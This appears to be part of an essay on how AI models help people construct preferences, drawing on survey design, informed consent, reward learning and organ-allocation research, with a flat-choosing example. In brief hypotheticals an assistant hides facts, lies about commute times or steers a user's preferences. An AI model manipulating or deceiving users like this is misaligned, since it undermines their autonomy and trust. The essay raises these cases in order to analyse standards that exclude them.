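### Limiting how far the assistant moves her

Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP model and treat preferences as something people construct through interaction. They criticise ParetoUD as likely to recommend inaction in many real situations, on the grounds that inaction always passes its test. But inaction is only certain to pass the part of the test that rules out harm, because that part compares each action with inaction. ParetoUD also rejects an action if another permitted action is better by some set of scores and no worse by any. In the example with the flats, doing nothing leaves the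 user where she is, which scores 2 in both rows. Leading her to A would score 10 and 3, so ParetoUD rejects doing nothing.

Their own proposal includes a limit on the assistant's influence. They compare the preferences a user is expected to have under the assistant's policy with those expected under a baseline policy, and limit both the difference at any one step and the total over time. This would let the user develop new preferences while preventing the assistant from changing her preferences too much or too quickly.

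Which openings the limit allows still depends on the baseline. Suppose, as before, that the user favours A by 3 points after the map and B by 1 after the photographs, so the two openings are 4 points apart, and the assistant may move her at most 3 points from the baseline. If the baseline is a friend who starts with the train journey and has the same effect as the map, the assistant may use only the map. If it is the listings site with its photographs, the assistant may use only the photographs. If it is equally likely to be either, she would favour A by 1 point on average. Each opening is then 2 points away, so the assistant may use either.

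Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the limits and the measure of distance for others to settle. They accept that a model that includes changes in what people want can't determine what an AI system should aim for until somebody decides which changes count as improvements. Similarly, when a user has no preference between A and B, somebody must decide which ways of forming one are good.

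## Replacing discovery with a good way of forming preferences

If nothing about the user settles whether she wants flat A or flat B, we could still judge the assistant by how it helped her decide, though not by whether it found an existing preference. Several researchers have proposed openly giving up the search for such a preference and setting standards for forming a new one.

### Architects and archaeologists

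Gregory and colleagues made this proposal for surveys that put a dollar value on environmental damage. In the United States, a company that pollutes a lake may have to pay for losses that nobody can repair, so someone has to say what those losses are worth. If people have no dollar values for lakes, no survey can uncover them. In a passage that Slovic quotes, Gregory and colleagues therefore argue that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects", building a value that they can defend.

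Researchers usually check a measurement against the thing it measures. Because Gregory and colleagues think there is no dollar value to check against, they judge the procedure instead. They want it to cover the different ways people value a place, keep refusals low, leave out considerations that the law treats as irrelevant, and leave the science to experts. They also fault the usual survey for asking what people would pay to prevent the damage, when the polluter owes the money. In one study of air quality, 35% of respondents refused to answer such a question or said zero, even though they showed on other scales that they cared strongly about cleaner air.

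Their alternative uses multi-attribute utility theory, a way of splitting a decision into parts, scoring each part and combining the scores. For a spill in Lake Michigan, an analyst would bring together between three and ten small groups, perhaps including environmental campaigners and members of the local chamber of commerce. The analysis has four steps:

1. Experts describe the lake before and after the spill, and the groups say what matters to them about the change. The analyst breaks each concern down until it reaches something measurable, such as the number of dead fish per acre of beach.
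2. The groups score the possible levels of each measure from 0 to 100, and say how much each measure should count.
3. The analyst adds up the weighted scores and converts the total into dollars, using something with a known price, such as a ton of fish lost to a fishery.
4. The analyst varies the scores and weights to see how much the total changes.

The analyst also checks the answers against each other. If a group says that a full change on one scale matters twice as much as a full change on a second, and that the second matters four times as much as a third, then the first should matter eight times as much as the third. If the group says five times, it has to revise at least one of its answers. As in Chu and Chu's experiment, revising makes the answers agree, but it doesn't show that the group had these ratios in mind before the meeting.

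There are good reasons to ask about the parts separately. Toronto residents said they would pay almost as much to save the fishing in a small area of Ontario as in the whole province. Scoring both amounts of fishing on one scale would make the difference harder to ignore. When groups arrive at different totals, the analyst also asks whether they could accept small changes that would bring the totals closer together. This would be indefensible if the analyst were only measuring existing values, but it is legitimate when helping people form them, just as an architect may ask clients to compromise on a design.

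Gregory and colleagues admitted that every method of asking affects the values people express, and that they couldn't know exactly how theirs would. They answered that their method leaves a full record, so anyone can see what people took into account. As far as they knew, nobody had yet used it to value environmental damage, so they offered an argument for the method, not evidence that it worked.

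With the flats, the most useful step would be the last. Suppose the assistant helps the user settle on 1.3 minutes of extra travel per square metre, and so recommends flat B. It could then try other rates that her tastes allow:

| Minutes per square metre | Value of B's extra 20 square metres | After subtracting 25 extra minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 20 minutes | A wins by 5 |
| 1.2 | 24 minutes | A wins by 1 |
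| 1.3 | 26 minutes | B wins by 1 |
| 1.5 | 30 minutes | B wins by 5 |

The recommendation of flat B depends on a figure that the conversation may have produced, whereas flat C loses at every rate. An assistant that reported only "flat B" would hide this difference.

### A building code, and the doctor's problem

In *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), Payne, Bettman and Schkade extended the architectural comparison, arguing that people who help to build preferences need a "building code". They described faults that can arise in forming a preference, gave guidelines for avoiding them, and proposed "building inspections" to test the finished result. For instance, someone who would pay the same to clean one lake as a hundred has probably not thought about the number of lakes, and a good procedure would make her consider it.

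Very different houses can meet the same building code. Similarly, an assistant that hid the length of the journey could fail a code for preferences, while a user who had carefully decided on A and another who had carefully decided on B could both pass. Both of the preferences that one user might have formed could also pass.

Slovic claims that when people construct preferences, truth lies in the process and not in the outcome. If two sound processes would lead the same user to different flats, his claim seems to give her two true preferences, which is a problem for it. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a sound process gives her a good reason to accept its result, even if another sound process would have led her to a different flat.

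Doctors face a similar problem with higher stakes. Slovic describes an unpublished 1991 paper on informed consent by the philosopher MacLean. Patients traditionally left decisions to their doctors, but under the newer model of shared decision making, the doctor gives information and advice and the patient is mainly responsible for the decision. This is supposed to respect the patient's autonomy and protect the doctor from the charge of imposing a treatment. MacLean argued that this justification fails if the patient forms her preference while the doctor is informing her about the options and asking what she wants. The doctor is then helping to form the preference that is supposed to authorise the treatment.

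MacLean thought doctors should help patients form preferences consciously and without dominating them, rather than take the decisions back. This requires more conversation than the usual consent procedure, but he gave no simple rules for doing it. Slovic suggests that doctor and patient work through the reasons for each option until the patient has a rationale she can rely on. He adds that a strong rationale may protect her from regret. This is good for a patient whose doctor advised her well, but it could equally keep a patient whose doctor steered her from feeling regret, which might have been the only sign that something had gone wrong.

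### Reflection before reward learning

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system that helps people think before it learns from them. In the main study, 21 participants watched a simulated agent collect apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. They judged whether it behaved "respectfully", a question few of them had probably considered before.

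Each participant first commented on a few varied examples. A language model then guessed which features she was using to judge them, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others to consider. She said why each feature did or didn't matter to her. If this changed her view, she could revisit the examples. The system then asked about the case it was least sure of, and a language model used the whole conversation to predict her judgment of new cases.

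After the conversation, participants labelled 50 cases. The researchers compared their system with a similar one that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue. A second study did the same with nine people and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare:

| Study | With reflective dialogue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful agent, 21 people | 68% | 59% |
| Self-driving car, 9 people | 65% | 53% |

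The first row shows the average of the accuracy on respectful cases and the accuracy on disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The second result is much less certain, because the margin of error on its 12-point gain runs from 4 to 27 points.

Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences. But participants labelled the cases only after talking to the system, so the transcript would help to predict a participant's labels whether the conversation helped her express a view she already held or gave her a new one. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have asked for labels both before and after the conversation, or given some participants a conversation with different suggestions.

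The interviews suggest that both happened. Five of the 21 participants in the first study described revising their ideas about respect in response to the system's alternatives, while at least one kept their original view. Even a revision could be partly a discovery. A participant who hadn't thought about garbage might realise, when the system mentioned it, that she had always disliked people who leave their mess for others, or she might never have cared about it and just found the suggestion reasonable.

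The car study gives slightly better evidence that people already had some of the values they expressed. Eight of the nine participants used the number of casualties, and eight used traffic rules. A simple model trained on everyone's labels predicted individual answers 77% of the time. Since each person had a separate conversation, this agreement probably reflects values they shared beforehand, although the same language model could have made similar suggestions to all of them.

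### Choosing what a transplant system should achieve

Organ allocation has a more developed version of the same idea. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) objects to the common practice of asking people which of two patients should receive an organ. It argues that this confuses the means with the ends, and that people should say what they want the whole system to achieve while a computer works out which allocations would achieve it.

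Their survey showed two possible results for the whole system at a time. One option might offer more years of life per donated heart, for example, but fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants chose one or said that it was too close to call. The method assumes that each person scores a result like this:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ × xᵢ, summed over six objectives

Here xᵢ is how well the system does on objective i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the weight the person gives that objective. The weights add up to 1.

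Every answer rules out some weights. Suppose the only two objectives are years of life, with weight w, and fairness, with weight 1 − w. An option that gains 0.2 on years of life and loses 0.3 on fairness is worth choosing only if 0.2w is greater than 0.3(1 − w), that is, if w is above 0.6. If the person chooses it but refuses another that gains 0.1 and loses 0.3, her w must be between 0.6 and 0.75. The method keeps choosing questions that narrow this range.

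Twenty-six people, recruited from academic communities, finished the survey. They needed between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of 39.8. They gave an average weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, but only 0.04 to the distance that hearts travel. The learned weights predicted 75.8% of their answers to ten further questions. When Zilberstein and colleagues left out the answers that were too close to call, the figure rose to 80%.

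This shows that people's answers were mostly consistent, but not that people had weights before the survey. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that each person has a true set of weights, and their proof that the method finds it depends on that assumption. Suppose someone's values allow any w between 0.5 and 0.8. She might still give the two answers above, and the method would put her weight between 0.6 and 0.75. Further questions would narrow that range to nearly a single number, whether or not she had one before the survey.

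The answer "too close to call" makes this worse. In the basic model it means that two options are exactly equal, so if she had said it about the first option, the method would have set her weight at 0.6. An answer that might mean "my values don't settle this" would have produced the most precise estimate. The researchers also analyse a version that allows a margin of error, but it still assumes she has one true weight, however wide the margin.

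The order of the objectives may also have affected the weights. On the survey screen that Zilberstein and colleagues show, years of life comes first, waiting-list survival second and distance last, and the average weights follow almost exactly that order. This may be a coincidence, since most people would probably put survival above distance anyway. Shuffling the rows and asking again a few weeks later would help to show how much the screen influenced each weight.

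The researchers then trained a policy to maximise the average weights and tested it in a simulation built on records from April to December 2019. They compared it with the current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life:

| | Current policy | Most years of life | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
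| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplants within a year of listing | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best achievable score | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The best achievable score is what a planner could reach if they knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. Since the scores are calculated with the weights from the survey, the 95% means that the computer is good at maximising a score based on those weights. The computer would probably have done about as well with other weights, so the 95% isn't evidence that people had these weights all along.

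However, the trained policy beats the current one on everything except distance. In this simulation, anyone who cares about all six objectives and doesn't give great weight to mileage should prefer it, even without exact weights. Participants may well have already had that ranking, as the user already ranked A above C. The choice between the trained policy and the simple rule is more like A against B. The trained policy gives up 0.11 years of life per donor and a few transplants within the first year, mainly in return for more transplants for disadvantaged patients. This choice depends on exact weights, which people are least likely to have had already for trade-offs like this one.

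Gregory and colleagues would also ask who chose the six objectives. Here the researchers chose them with clinical experts, but Gregory and colleagues would have started by asking the people affected. A participant who cared about never passing over the sickest patient could not have expressed this by choosing between these totals.

### Standards for an assistant's influence

Neither of these systems tells us how much influence is too much, or what kind. Kanwal and Tran propose five conditions on how a person's preferences may change while she uses an AI system. One is the limit on the assistant's influence, measured against a baseline. Another, which they call inner coherence, covers conflict between different layers of what she wants, such as a momentary urge and a lasting commitment:

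Σ γᵗ × D(t) ≤ ε, summed over every time t

D(t) measures how far the layers disagree at time t, γ can give less weight to later disagreement, and ε is the most total disagreement the designers will tolerate. An assistant would break this condition if it kept encouraging the user to work longer hours to afford a bigger flat for her family, and she hardly ever saw them as a result.

A third condition, reflective endorsement, is that she should not look back at the end and think that some readily available alternative would have been better. The fourth, epistemic integrity, is that the assistant should not, on average, increase any factual error that affects what she wants. The last is that when the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, perhaps by suggesting a six-month lease instead of a three-year one.

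These conditions would exclude a lot of bad help. For example, epistemic integrity rules out falsely telling her that flat C is five minutes from work. But the first four conditions could all permit an assistant to lead her to either A or B, because her preferences could be coherent, well informed and free of regret whichever of the two she chose. Reflective endorsement also faces Pettigrew's objection to judging nudges afterwards, since she may endorse the choice only because the assistant influenced her.

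The conditions can conflict as well. Suppose the user thinks the journey from B takes 20 minutes, and learning that it takes 50 would move her 5 points towards A. If the assistant may move her only 3 points from a baseline where she never finds out, it isn't allowed to tell her. Epistemic integrity doesn't help, because it requires the assistant only to avoid making her error worse, not to correct it. Designers could avoid this by choosing a baseline where she already knows the facts, or by not counting changes caused by true information. Either way, they would be deciding which influences are legitimate before measuring them.

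Kanwal and Tran also keep some role for discovery. Their system tries to improve its estimate of a hidden target, the person's true well-being, which includes both how well her life goes and whether she gets what she wants. The five conditions limit how the system may pursue that target.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. Tenants, landlords and developers might agree, for example, that a letting assistant must give the door-to-door journey time, show every flat in the same format, and say who pays it. This approach suits decisions that affect many people at once, such as which opening a million users see first. The negotiators would form some of their views while negotiating, and landlords might have better lawyers, but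 the rules would at least be public and people could change them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick" models of value, which record what people care about with more structure than a ranking or a score. From the user's answer about space, an assistant might record that she wants to be someone her friends can stay with, rather than recording a rate per square metre. It could then suggest flat A with a sofa bed, which no rate would have led it to consider. The proposal also covers institutions, so it would apply to the listings site and the landlords' photographs as well as the assistant. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what good alignment would look like without explaining how to train a system to achieve it. Even a full description of the user's values might leave flats A and B unranked.

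### What she would want after ideal reflection

We could imagine improving the procedure until nothing was left to improve. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes something like this for a very powerful AI system. In his example, a person who wants a diamond picks box A, although the diamond is in box B. In another sense she wants box B, because she would choose it if she knew more. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what people would want if they also thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. He would have the system act where humanity's extrapolated wishes agree.

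The diamond is an easy case because one fact corrects the mistake and the person's goal stays the same. For the flats, suppose the user could live in each for a year and remember both perfectly before choosing. If she would prefer A whichever she lived in first, there is a strong case that A suits what she already cared about. But a year in B might lead her to enjoy having friends to stay, while a year in A might make any long journey seem unbearable. Her preference could then depend on where she lived first, and we would have to decide which order was ideal.

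Joe Carlsmith develops this problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), arguing that different ways of idealising a person could lead to different values, and that there may be no fact about which way is right. Even if idealising her only means giving her more knowledge and more time, somebody still has to decide what she learns first, whom she talks to, and which changes in her character count as growth. A version of her who had reflected for a thousand years might want things that repel her today, and it isn't obvious that she should defer to that version.

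So when her present values don't settle a question, ideal reflection may not settle it either. It can still correct mistakes. If every reasonable form of reflection led her to A, the assistant would have good grounds for saying she was wrong to choose B. But the assistant can't run any of these imaginary lives, so in practice it would have to predict where they would lead.

### Who chooses the procedure?

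Every proposal so far requires somebody to choose a procedure, whether the analyst's four steps, a baseline or a form of ideal reflection. If the developer chooses, the developer's values help determine which flat the user takes. If the user chooses, she may form her preference between procedures while the assistant describes them, as she might with the flats. She would then need a second procedure for choosing the first, and a third for choosing the second, with no obvious place to stop.

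Yudkowsky partly anticipates this by asking for people's wishes to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". That gives people authority over the method, but finding out what they wish still requires starting with a particular method.

The regress is less damaging if people already have some settled views about procedures. The user may have no view on whether to see a map or photographs first, but she almost certainly doesn't want the assistant to lie to her, hide the rent until she has signed, or keep asking until she is too tired to object. The assistant can test these views the same way it tests her ranking of flats. If she rejects a procedure every time, it can be ruled out on the basis of her own values, without anyone first having to find the best procedure.

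Some people's views about which procedures are good were themselves formed by bad procedures. A patient who has learnt never to question doctors may sincerely approve of a consultation in which the doctor makes every decision. Her approval matters, but it can't be the only test, and anyone who adds another test relies partly on their own values. The reply therefore narrows the choice of procedures but doesn't make that choice neutral.

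Several acceptable procedures may remain. If they all lead her to prefer flat A, the assistant can recommend it without deciding which procedure is best. If some lead her to prefer A and others B, it can show her both the map and the photographs, tell her that her answer seems to depend on which she saw last, and leave the decision to her. It would still have to show one of them first, but she could ask to see them again in the opposite order.
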